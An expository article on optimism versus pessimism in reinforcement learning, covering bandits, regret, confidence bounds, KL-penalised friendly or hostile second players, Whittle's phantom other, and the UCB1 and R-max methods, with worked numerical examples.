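# Optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning as assumptions about a friendly or hostile environment

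## What an agent assumes when it does not know

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the consequences of actions. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and its task is to make the total reward large over time. It nearly always has to act before it knows what all its actions would lead to. Optimism and pessimism are opposite rules for choosing an action without that knowledge. An optimistic agent picks the action that looks best under the most favourable model of the environment that is still consistent with the data, while a pessimistic agent uses the least favourable model it still considers possible. Researchers have proofs in favour of both rules, and the two can recommend quite different actions on the same data.

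### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which the rules lead to different choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown average payoff, and must repeatedly choose where to put the next coin. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the interest in such problems to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient. Each option is an arm, and using it once is a pull. In the basic version, a pull does not change the machines.

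Most real decisions have after-effects, and the Markov decision process (MDP) includes them. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a patient's vital signs as the state and a treatment as the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, often with later rewards discounted. A bandit is an MDP with one state, where choosing a policy means choosing an arm, so much of what is true of arms is also true of policies.

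Researchers commonly score a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always following the best policy. In a bandit, if arm i gives Δᵢ less reward on average than the best arm, the expected regret is the sum over all arms of Δᵢ times the expected number of pulls of arm i. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret, because it compares averages and ignores the luck of particular pulls. For example, if the best arm gives an average reward of 0.60, pulling an arm that averages 0.50 twenty times adds 2 to the regret.

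An online agent gathers its own data, so what it tries determines what it learns. An offline agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, usually a log of what some other policy did, without trying anything out. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, attribute the interest in offline learning to the shortage of good simulators for people. A program can play millions of simulated games, whereas nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, go further, arguing that most real-life problems are offline because experiments are often unsafe, illegal or expensive.

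### What data can remove and what they cannot

Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 on 60% of pulls and 0 on the rest. After 400 pulls, an agent can estimate that rate fairly well but still cannot tell what the next pull will give. More pulls reduce its uncertainty about the average reward (epistemic uncertainty), but not the randomness of each reward (aleatoric uncertainty).

Optimism and pessimism, as defined above, concern what the agent has yet to learn, so pessimism differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse gambler may refuse a coin flip with known odds, but pessimism alone gives no reason to refuse it, because the agent does not have to assume anything about the odds.

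The two uncertainties interact, since noisy payoffs take longer to average out. Yin and colleagues give a bound on how far a pessimistic offline method falls short of the best policy, and its main term grows with the variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. In a deterministic system that variance is zero, so the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, instead of the usual 1/√n.

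A confidence interval puts a number on what the agent has yet to learn. A 95% interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies one: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent pulls lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true average. Call this distance the half-width. Halving it takes four times as many pulls. A confidence set extends the idea from a single number to the whole environment. It is the set of models that the data have not ruled out at a stated confidence, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For a bandit, a model is a list of average payoffs, one for each arm. For an MDP it also includes the probabilities of moving between states.

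### One dataset, three choices

An agent with a set of possible models can use the set in three ways. V(π, M) is the value of policy π if model M is correct.

- Optimism: choose the π that maximises the largest V(π, M) over the models in the set.
- Pessimism: choose the π that maximises the smallest V(π, M) over the models in the set.
- Averaging: give each model a weight and choose the π that maximises the weighted average of V(π, M).

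Under the optimistic rule, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, the agent finds the most favourable of the plausible environments and takes the decision that would be optimal there. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) summarise the pessimistic rule in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." A Bayesian agent averages over models of the environment, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that model after seeing the data.

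A small example shows how much the rules can differ. An agent has pulled three arms 400, 10 and 2 times, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives the following.

| Arm | Pulls | Average payoff | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Second | 10 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| Third | 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.46 | 1.46 |

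The optimist pulls the third arm because it has the highest upper bound, even though it has the lowest average of the three. The pessimist pulls the first arm because it has the highest lower bound. An agent that compares only the averages pulls the second.

The table treats each interval separately. Widening all three so that they hold jointly with 95% confidence gives half-widths of about 0.08, 0.49 and 1.09, and leaves the three choices unchanged. The upper bound of 1.46 is also higher than any possible average payoff, since payoffs cannot exceed 1. If the agent caps the upper bounds at 1, the second and third arms tie, and the optimist needs another reason to choose between them.

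These choices belong to a single family. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, score each arm by its average plus c/√n, where n is the number of times that arm was pulled and c is a weight the designer picks. A positive c rewards uncertainty, and a negative c penalizes it. The half-widths in the table correspond to a c of about ±1.36, but much smaller values change the decision here. The agent picks the second arm only while c lies between about −0.38 and 0.51. Below that range it picks the first arm, and above it the third.

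Choosing the second arm still involves an assumption, because averaging requires a choice of weights. Suppose the agent begins as if it had already seen 20 pulls of each arm with an average of 0.50, a mild presumption that arms are mediocre. Its estimates become about 0.60, 0.57 and 0.50, and it now prefers the first arm, even though the calculation includes no penalty for uncertainty.

A worst-case comparison does not settle which value of c is right either. For a single choice from fixed data, Xiao and colleagues prove that every c within a suitable range on either side of zero has nearly the same worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor. The rules do perform differently in particular cases. If the data collector mostly pulled good arms, the lower-bound rule picks one of them. If the collector pulled all the bad arms and neglected the good ones, the upper-bound rule does better because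 it favors the neglected arms.

### Believing and acting as if

The optimist and the pessimist in the table use the same averages and half-widths, but the optimist adds the half-width and the pessimist subtracts it. Adding it gives the payoff an arm would have if a well-wisher could place its true average anywhere in the interval, and subtracting it gives the payoff if an enemy could. This suggests that, in general, the sign of the uncertainty term acts like a belief about whether the environment is friendly or hostile. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a game with a second player, in which an inverse temperature β is positive for a helper and negative for an opponent. We call this number the attitude parameter and write it as η.

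*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns a probability to each of its world-models and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. To act, it takes its most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. Cohen and Hutter remark that "it looks as though the pessimistic agent believes there is an adversary", but the agent's probabilities contain no such belief. The pessimism comes entirely from the decision rule. Replacing the minimum in that rule with a maximum would make the agent an optimist, and it would still form the same beliefs from the same history.

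The three arms show the same separation between prediction and action. The optimist and the pessimist could both predict an average payoff of 0.50 for the third arm. The optimist then acts as if the average were 1.46 and the pessimist as if it were −0.46, although neither value is possible.

In some problems no belief at all would produce the pessimist's behaviour. Suppose a prize of 1 lies at the end of each of two corridors, one of the corridors is blocked, and the agent does not know which. It may also stay put and collect 0.3. An agent that must commit to one option and judges each by its worst case values both corridors at 0, since either might be the blocked one, and so it stays put. Yet whatever probability an agent assigns to the left corridor being blocked, one of the two corridors is worth at least 0.5 to it. An agent that maximised expected reward would therefore never settle for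 0.3, however gloomy its beliefs. (If the pessimist may choose its corridor by flipping a coin, it can guarantee itself 0.5 on average, and the oddity disappears.)

The choice between a bonus and a penalty for uncertainty is better judged as a practical decision than as a belief about the environment, which evidence should correct. A designer may sensibly change a bonus into a penalty when the experiments stop, even with no new evidence and no change in the environment, because the consequences of being too optimistic or too pessimistic have changed.

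### The questions that decide the choice

Five questions bear on that cost. They are separate questions, and a single problem can answer them in ways that favour different signs.

If the agent can gather more data, an optimistic error tends to correct itself. Suppose the third arm is worth 0.50 and its payoffs keep averaging that. After about 66 pulls in all, its upper bound drops below the first arm's 0.67, and the agent has lost roughly 6 units of reward compared with pulling the first arm throughout. Upper-confidence methods such as UCB1 depend on this self-correction. An offline agent that settles on the third arm for 10,000 uses loses about 1,000 units and never finds out, which is the argument for lower-confidence methods. Steier explains the difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data sample the states and actions that a policy would visit. An exploring agent produces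 its own coverage as it acts, but an offline agent is limited to what the log contains.

The payoffs discussed so far have been real ones, observed with noise, but in some systems the agent maximises an estimate of what people want, fitted to a limited number of their judgments. Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound on how much a decision-maker can lose by maximising a proxy for its true objective. Underestimating an option does little damage as long as some good option keeps a roughly accurate score, but a large overestimate of a single option can be enough to make the agent choose it.

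An agent may be deployed in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in. Ortega and Legg mention an agent trained in a simulator that its designers know is inaccurate, though they do not know where. The designers can prepare for this by assuming that the real world differs from the simulator in a hostile way. More simulated data would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the simulator, but not the difference between the simulator and the real world.

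When the environment reacts to the agent, the agent may face a real opponent rather than an imagined one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round, and may watch how the gambler plays before setting the next ones. When the owner reacts this way, regret becomes ambiguous. It compares the gambler's winnings with those from always playing one machine, but the owner might have set different payoffs if the gambler had done that.

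Regret counts a bad choice as a loss and assumes the agent has the same options afterward, but some mistakes permanently remove options. Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to keep their agent out of new kinds of failure. Because pessimism also discourages exploration, they add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action when the agent asks. Under their assumptions, and with enough pessimism, the agent will with high probability never itself cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even when its designers could not have specified that event in advance.

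## Uncertainty as a second player who helps or hinders

The bonus and the penalty correspond to a friendly and a hostile second player, each of which can set an arm's payoff only within that arm's confidence interval. A more flexible game lets the second player change the payoffs by any amount, but lowers its score for doing so. This game has an exact solution, in which one number determines whether uncertainty counts for or against an option, and by how much.

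### What the second player pays

Suppose the agent's own probabilities for a payoff r form a distribution p. The second player replaces p with another distribution q, and the agent collects a payoff from q. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of q from p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(r) log( q(r) / p(r) )

The sum runs over the possible payoffs, and the logarithm is natural. D is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For example, if a fair coin pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, raising the probability of heads to 0.73 gives a divergence of about 0.11, and making heads certain gives log 2, or about 0.69.

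D also measures how quickly data would reveal the change. It is the average evidence per observation, in units of log-odds, that q rather than p is producing the payoffs. Five flips of the 0.73 coin typically give odds of less than 2 to 1 against the coin being fair, while a hundred flips give odds of tens of thousands to 1. An agent with little data could therefore easily have missed an alteration with a small D. The decision maker in Hansen and Sargent (2004), *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, has this sort of doubt. Like an econometrician with a finite dataset, he thinks his model is a good approximation but cannot rule out others close to it.

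D, and so the penalty, is infinite if q gives any probability to a payoff that p rules out. The second player can therefore make a rare disaster common, but it cannot introduce one that the agent considered impossible.

### The effective value

The attitude parameter η sets both the second player's aim and its price. The two players' common objective is

E_q[r] − (1/η) D(q‖p),

where E_q[r] is the average payoff under q. A helper has a positive η and chooses q to make this quantity as large as possible. With a negative η the second term becomes an addition, and a hostile player chooses q to make the total as small as possible. Either way, one unit of divergence costs 1/|η| units of payoff, so a larger |η| means a more powerful second player.

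To find the best q, multiply each payoff's probability by exp(ηr) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

q*(r) = p(r) exp(ηr) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(ηr)].

This "tilted" distribution favours high payoffs if η is positive and low payoffs if η is negative. Its definition gives log(q*(r)/p(r)) = ηr − log Z. Writing log(q/p) as log(q/q*) + log(q*/p) and averaging over q then gives

D(q‖p) = D(q‖q*) + η E_q[r] − log Z.

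Substituting this into the objective cancels the average payoff and leaves

(1/η) log Z − (1/η) D(q‖q*).

Only the second term depends on q. Since D(q‖q*) is never negative, a helper loses by making it larger than zero, and so does a foe, for whom it enters with the opposite sign. Both therefore choose q = q*, and the game is worth

(1/η) log E_p[exp(ηr)].

This is the effective value, the single number that replaces the uncertain payoff. It comes from a duality between free energy (the logarithm of an average exponential) and relative entropy (another name for KL divergence). Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, credit this duality to Dai Pra and colleagues and use it to turn a control problem with an exponential cost into a game.

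For the fair coin at η = 1, the helper raises the probability of heads to 0.73. Subtracting its penalty of 0.11 gives an effective value of 0.62. At η = −1, the foe lowers the probability to 0.27, and adding its penalty of 0.11 gives 0.38. At η = 10 and η = −10, the effective values are 0.93 and 0.07. As η tends to 0, the effective value tends to the mean. As |η| grows, it approaches the best payoff possible under p if η is positive, and the worst if η is negative.

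If r has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E_p[exp(ηr)] = exp(ημ + η²σ²/2), and the effective value is exactly

μ + ησ²/2.

Tilting a Gaussian shifts its mean by ησ² without changing its width. The penalty for this shift is half the size of the shift, so only half of the shift remains in the formula. High variance makes an option more attractive to an agent with a helper and less attractive to an agent with a foe, because the second player incurs a smaller penalty for shifting a wide distribution than for shifting a narrow one by the same amount.

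For other distributions, the same formula is an approximation for small η. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the later terms in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The next term is η²κ₃/6, where κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and it has the same sign for a helper as for a foe. The two effective values are equally far from the mean only when the distribution is symmetric. They also warn that the Gaussian formula can fall below every payoff the agent considers possible, as it does for the coin at η = −10, where it gives −0.75.

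They study training language models on rewards fitted to human judgments. They derive the pessimistic formula from an adversary subject to a KL penalty, as above, but derive the optimistic one without a helper. They assume that the probability that a response is "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward, and then average that probability over the unknown reward. The formula can therefore be derived without a second player, although a second player remains one way to interpret it.

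An effective value below the mean can express either risk aversion or pessimism, depending on whether p describes known odds or the agent's beliefs about an unknown average. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Hansen and Sargent show that, in their setting, someone who fears that his model is wrong follows the same decision rule as someone who trusts the model completely but dislikes risk. The difference appears only as data accumulate, because pessimism then fades while risk aversion remains.

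### A price or a fixed limit

The second player might instead pay nothing but have to keep D(q‖p) at or below a fixed limit ρ. The best alteration is still a tilted distribution, since tilting gives the largest change in the average for any given divergence. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by a distance d produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so the limit allows a move of σ√(2ρ) and the value of the game is

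μ ± σ√(2ρ),

with a plus for a helper and a minus for a foe. The priced game leads to the same answer. The helper's value under a limit is the smallest value, over positive η, of ρ/η plus the effective value. For a Gaussian that means minimising ρ/η + μ + ησ²/2, and the minimum is at η = √(2ρ)/σ.

A confidence bound also adds or subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of n pulls has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n. If the agent uses that maximum and treats its uncertainty about the average as Gaussian, the bonus becomes √(ρ/(2n)). This equals Hoeffding's half-width when ρ = ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.05, ρ is about 3.69, and the formula gives the half-widths in the three-arm example. The optimist in that example therefore chose as if a helper were working under this limit ρ.

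Under a price, the bonus or penalty on the same arms is η/(8n). It shrinks as 1/n, whereas under a limit it shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data cuts a price-based bonus to a quarter but a limit-based one only to half. An agent that expects a priced helper therefore stops exploring an arm sooner. In the three-arm example, an agent that assumes a price picks the second arm when η is between about −8.2 and 4, the first arm below that range and the third above it.

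The two versions also respond differently to a change in reward units. Recording rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies σ√(2ρ) by 100, as it should, and ρ can stay the same. A designer who uses a penalty has to divide η by 100 to keep the same behaviour. However, a fixed limit can allow too large a change in p when p has few outcomes. Any limit above 0.69 lets a helper make the fair coin land heads every time, whereas a helper under a penalty never makes heads certain.

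### The phantom other

Control engineers linked noise to a second player decades before the work on bandits with attitudes. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) solved two problems in which a controller steers a noisy linear system and is scored by the expected value of an exponential of a quadratic cost. He showed that the best controllers are the same as those for two games with quadratic costs, one cooperative and one noncooperative. These controllers depend on how much noise there is, whereas the best controller for the ordinary quadratic problem can act as if the noise always equalled its average, a property called certainty equivalence.

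Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work and showed that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds. The controller may still replace the noise with a single value, but this is now the value a second player would pick rather than the average. Whittle called this player the "phantom other". *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), lecture notes based on his work, explains the idea with a one-step problem.

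An object lies at distance x from where it should be. The controller moves it by u towards the target, and noise w with mean 0 and variance Σ then disturbs it. The cost is

C = ½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)²],

where R is the weight on effort and S the weight on the remaining distance. The payoff is −C. In the equivalent game nothing is random, and the phantom other chooses w. Both players look at a quantity that Whittle called the stress:

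½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)² + w²/(ηΣ)].

The controller picks u to minimise the stress. A helper picks w to minimise it too, and the last term is a penalty on w. A foe picks w to maximise the stress, and η is negative, so the last term is subtracted. When R, S, x and Σ all equal 1, the solution is u = 1/(2 + η).

| η | Controller's move u | Phantom other's push w | Distance left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
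| +1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | +0.33 | 0.67 |

The optimist moves the object less because it expects a push in the right direction, while the pessimist moves it more. If the noise variance is only 0.5, the pessimist in the last row moves it by 0.57. The neutral controller moves it by 0.50 regardless of the noise.

Pessimism calls for more action in this problem, and *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) reports the same tendency in two economic models. A pessimistic central bank changes interest rates more sharply in response to the economy, and inflation becomes less volatile. A pessimistic monopolist produces more, which makes its profits steadier but lower on average.

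Too much pessimism leaves the controller with no solution. In the example this happens at η = −1, where the extra cost a foe can cause by pushing grows at least as fast as the penalty for pushing. Even if the controller moves the object all the way to the target, the foe can still widen the noise without limit, so the expectation in the effective value is infinite for every u. Whittle called this neurotic breakdown, meaning that the controller's pessimism overrides everything that is known about the noise.

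The lecture notes, which write θ for −η, place the breakdown in this example at θ = 2, where the formula for u becomes infinite. It occurs at θ = 1, where the condition they derive for a finite expectation, θΣS < 1, first fails. At θ = 1.5 the formula recommends moving the object by 2, twice the distance to the target, but every move already has an infinite effective cost, so the recommendation is meaningless. The notes also describe the phantom other as opposing the controller when θ is negative, although they define a positive θ as risk averse. This mistake may come from the sign convention in Whittle's 1981 paper, which uses −θ to measure risk aversion.

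In euphoria, the optimistic counterpart of the breakdown, the effective value becomes infinitely good. This requires a payoff that can grow without bound, so it cannot happen in this example, where a helper can do no better than bring the object to the target. If the controller instead earned ½(x − u + w)² for the remaining distance, the effective value would become infinite at η = +1.

### An environment that reacts to a strategy

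So far the agent has committed to one action. In *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015), the agent chooses a mixture of arms and the bandit adapts to that mixture. One parameter sets the bandit's attitude, from cooperative to fully adversarial. Ortega and Legg extend the model from Gaussian payoffs to any game with a finite list of moves.

In their game the agent chooses an action x and the environment chooses a move z, such as where to place a reward. U(x,z) is the agent's payoff. Each side starts from a default strategy, Q(x) or Q(z), and changes it to P(x) or P(z) at a cost. The objective is

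J = E[U(x,z)] − (1/α) D(P(x)‖Q(x)) − (1/η) D(P(z)‖Q(z)).

The number α describes how freely the agent can depart from its own default. At α = 0 it cannot depart at all, and at large α it maximises its payoff almost perfectly. The agent always tries to make J large. The environment tries to make J large if η is positive and small if η is negative.

Each side's best response to the other is a tilted distribution:

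- the agent chooses P(x) proportional to Q(x) exp(α U(x)), where U(x) is the average payoff of action x against the environment's present strategy;
- the environment chooses P(z) proportional to Q(z) exp(η U(z)), where U(z) is the agent's average payoff when the environment plays z.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Ortega and Legg prove that one always exists, using Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a compact, convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged. With a foe, the minimax theorem also applies, so the value of J is the same whichever side optimises first.

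They tried the game on a bandit with four arms. The average payoffs rise in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2, while the standard deviations fall from 2 to 1, so the fourth arm has the best average and is also the most predictable. They set α to 30 and varied η from −3 to 3. Near η = 0 the agent mostly pulled the fourth arm. With a foe it randomised over several arms. With a friend it settled on a single arm, and as η rose it switched to arms with higher variance.

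The Gaussian formula explains most of this. Treat the four payoffs as independent, ignore the agent's own cost, and let pᵢ be the probability that the agent pulls arm i. The environment knows these probabilities but not which arm the agent will actually pull, so what it can influence is the weighted sum of the payoffs. The effective value of the agent's strategy is then

Σ pᵢμᵢ + (η/2) Σ pᵢ²σᵢ².

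Spreading the probabilities makes the sum of their squares smaller, which reduces the damage a foe can do but also wastes some of a friend's help. The table uses this formula to compare three strategies on Ortega and Legg's arms. The mixture is the best reply to a foe with η = −1, and pulls the four arms 5%, 11%, 25% and 59% of the time.

| Strategy | Foe, η = −1 | Indifferent, η = 0 | Friend, η = +1 |
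|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Always the fourth arm | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Always the first arm | −2.20 | −0.20 | 1.80 |

Each strategy is the best of the three in one column. An agent that hedges against a friendly environment gives up most of what it could have gained, and Ortega and Legg stress that misjudging the environment's attitude hurts the agent in this case too. The agent loses more when it assumes a hostile environment is friendly.

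The figures for the first arm need some caution because they rely on the tails of a Gaussian, which let a friend or a foe reach any payoff for a finite penalty. Ortega and Legg truncated their distributions, which limits how far the environment can shift an arm's payoff. Without truncation, the agent would switch straight from the fourth arm to the first at an η of about 0.27.

In an ordinary bandit, an arm's average payoff does not depend on how often the agent plans to pull it. Here the environment shifts the average of arm i by ηpᵢσᵢ², so the average depends on the agent's strategy. If the agent always pulls the fourth arm against the foe in the table, that arm's average falls from 0.20 to −0.80. The best mixture pulls it 59% of the time, and its average falls only to −0.39. The other three arms have the same average under this mixture, so the agent gains nothing by favouring one of them.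 An agent that judges each arm by its past payoffs, without accounting for how its own strategy affected them, can choose badly. On a poster for their 2015 paper, Ortega and colleagues report that UCB1 did not converge to the best mixture.

Randomising helps only because the environment cannot see the result of the agent's draw. If the environment could wait until the agent had chosen an arm and then alter that arm's payoff, the strategy would be worth the weighted average of the single-arm values, so the agent would do best by always pulling the fourth arm, which is worth −0.30.

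In a friendly environment, the difficulty is different, because the agent and the environment can settle on a poor equilibrium. Ortega and Legg's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one. If the agent always pulls the fourth arm, a friend with η = 1 puts all its effort into that arm and raises its average to 1.20. The other arms' averages stay the same, so neither side has a reason to change on its own, although both would do better if they moved to the first arm together.

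Ortega and Legg found similar behaviour in a classification task. The agent drew a line through a grid of 25 points to separate two classes, and the environment chose the labels. At η = −0.1, the environment changed labels near the agent's line, where small changes could cause errors. At η = −1, it flipped nearly all the labels. When the agent could respond, it prevented the complete flip by slightly randomising its line. With a friendly environment at η = 1, both sides chose less randomly, and the agent's line matched almost all the labels.

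### What a single round leaves out

In all of this the two players meet once. Most reinforcement learning problems are sequential, and Ortega and Legg leave that case to later work, which they expect to need new methods of reasoning backwards from the last move. Control theorists and economists already have such methods for some sequential problems with a foe. They apply the effective value at every step:

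V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ (1/η) log E[exp(η V(s′))] ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, s′ is the next state, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The usual equation for a state's value uses the plain average of V(s′) instead of the effective value.

The difference between a penalty and a limit becomes much larger over several steps. Suppose an agent collects 100 independent Gaussian payoffs, each with standard deviation σ. A foe with a fresh limit of ρ at every step can lower the total by 100σ√(2ρ). A foe with one limit of ρ for the whole run can lower it by only 10σ√(2ρ), because the total has a standard deviation of 10σ. With a penalty instead of a limit, the total penalty is the same whether it is counted step by step or all at once. Hansen and Sargent put a single limit on the discounted sum of the squared distortions, whereas robust Markov decision processes,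 which protect a policy against errors in the transition probabilities, usually renew the limit at every state.

A sequential foe can also respond to what has happened so far. In Hansen and Sargent's game, it chooses its push in each period after seeing the current state. This protects the decision maker against errors in the system's dynamics, since a constant push could only represent a constant error. They show that the decision rule stays the same even if the foe must commit to a complete plan at the start. So there is a single distorted model under which an ordinary maximiser of expected reward would behave exactly like the pessimist. The agent in the two corridors, which had to commit to one option, had no such model to justify its choice.

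Lleo and Runggaldier study a controller that explores by varying its actions at random. The opponent in their game can shift this random variation as well as the noise in the environment, so it can exploit the controller's exploration.

Results for one round may not carry over to many. Vitale cites studies in which a risk-averse trader with private information trades more cautiously than a risk-neutral one in a single auction but more aggressively in a sequence of auctions. Repeated rounds also let an agent use what it learns. In a single round, its only reason to prefer a high-variance arm with a lower average is that it expects the environment to help. Over many rounds, it has another reason even if the environment is indifferent, because it can learn something from each pull of an uncertain arm and use it later.

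## Why optimism works when the agent can keep trying

Optimistic errors tend to correct themselves when the agent can keep trying, but pessimistic ones do not. An agent that underestimates an option chooses something else and never collects the data that would correct the mistake, so it does better to overestimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this principle to Lai and Robbins, who published it in 1985. The principle doesn't specify how large the bonus for uncertainty should be relative to the estimated reward.

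### The size of the bonus

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple answer for arms that pay between 0 and 1. Their method, UCB1, pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index,

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is how many of them went to that arm.

The bonus comes from a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that the average of n pulls falls short of the true average by c or more is at most exp(−2nc²). Let t be the total number of pulls so far. Setting c to the bonus, √(2 ln t / n), makes this bound t⁻⁴, which is 1 in 10,000 after ten pulls and 1 in 100 million after a hundred. A fixed confidence level would leave a lasting chance of dismissing the best arm, and over a long run that chance would account for most of the regret.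 Because ln t keeps growing, an arm's bonus rises while the agent ignores it, so UCB1 eventually retries every arm. In the game with a second player, a helper whose limit ρ is 4 ln t produces the same bonus.

Suppose UCB1 pulls an arm whose true average is Δ below the best. At least one of these must then be true:

- the best arm's index is below its own true average;
- the worse arm's average payoff is above its true average by more than the bonus;
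- the worse arm's bonus is larger than Δ/2.

If all three were false, the best arm would have the higher index. The first two are rare estimation errors that together account for at most π²/3, or about 3.3, expected pulls of the worse arm, however long the agent plays. The third becomes false once the agent has pulled the worse arm 8 ln t / Δ² times, because each pull shrinks the bonus. So an optimistic choice either is good or reduces the uncertainty that made the arm attractive.

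Adding these up and multiplying by Δ gives the bound on expected regret after T rounds. With two arms it is

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ.

### An unlucky start

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms in each of 10,000 rounds. It knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 on 90% of pulls and 0 on the rest, but its first pull gives 0.

An agent that chooses by lower bounds compares 0.5 for the known arm with a number below zero for the other, so it stays with the known arm for the remaining rounds and loses about 4,000. It would do the same if the first pull had paid 1, because the lower end of a 95% interval would still have been −0.36. The better arm would need eight payoffs of 1 in a row to raise its lower bound above 0.5, but this agent never pulls it again.

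An agent that chooses by averages alone does depend on luck. It abandons the better arm for good if that arm's average ever drops below 0.5, which happens with probability 1/9, so its expected regret over all possible starts is about 440.

UCB1 returns to the better arm in round 5, when that arm's index is 1.67 and the other's is 1.46. Even if the better arm's first five pulls all gave a reward of 0, a 1 in 100,000 chance, UCB1 would pull it a sixth time in round 23. With Δ = 0.4, UCB1's expected regret, which averages over lucky and unlucky starts, is at most 184.2 + 1.7, or about 186.

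| The agent chooses by | Expected regret, 10,000 rounds | Expected regret, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | about 4,000 | about 40,000 |
| Average payoff | about 440 | about 4,400 |
| UCB1 index | at most 186 | at most 232 |

The bound is loose. UCB1 stops favouring the known arm when the two indices are roughly equal, which by round 10,000 takes about 94 pulls and adds about 38 to the regret. The bound is also useless for short runs, because until about round 290 it is higher than the regret from pulling the wrong arm every time.

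Lai and Robbins proved that, for any method that does well across a whole family of problems, the number of pulls of a worse arm must eventually grow at least as fast as ln T / D, where T is the number of rounds and D is the KL divergence of the worse arm's payoffs from the best arm's. If the 0.5 arm also paid in ones and zeros, ln T / D would be about 18 pulls over 10,000 rounds.

UCB1's bonus is larger than logarithmic regret requires. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove logarithmic regret for bonuses of √(α ln t / (2n)) with any α above 2, and UCB1 uses α = 4. Setting α to 2.2 lowers the bound in the example to about 112. Setting it too low is risky, though, because a smaller bonus means less exploration. When Auer and colleagues tuned several methods in simulations of 100,000 pulls, too little exploration made regret grow in proportion to time, while too much kept the growth logarithmic but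 made it steeper.

In their simulations, a method that doesn't use optimism did best on most of the seven test problems. It usually pulls the arm with the best average, and pulls a random arm with a probability that falls as 1/t. But it needed a different setting for each problem, and its performance fell quickly when the setting was wrong. A version of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance performed about as well in most cases without this tuning, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

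### Places the agent has not been

In an MDP, the action an agent knows least about may be many steps away, so the agent has to plan a route to it. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) add an imaginary state to the agent's model where every action gives the maximum reward forever. Until the agent has tried an action in a given state often enough, it assumes that the action leads to this imaginary state. After that, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the frequencies it has observed. The agent repeatedly uses this model to compute the best plan for the next T steps and follows it.

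R-max has no separate rule for when to explore. Its plan leads to unknown actions whenever their assumed reward justifies the steps needed to reach them, and the agent does not need to know in advance whether it will explore or exploit. The proof that this works is short if we assume that the model is exact wherever it is based on data. Let p be the probability that the plan reaches an unknown action within T steps.

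1. The plan's average reward in the model is at least as high as the best achievable in reality, because the model errs only upwards.
2. The model and reality differ only on paths that reach an unknown action, so the plan's real average reward is lower than its modelled one by at most p times the maximum reward.
3. The plan's real average reward is therefore within p times the maximum reward of the best achievable.

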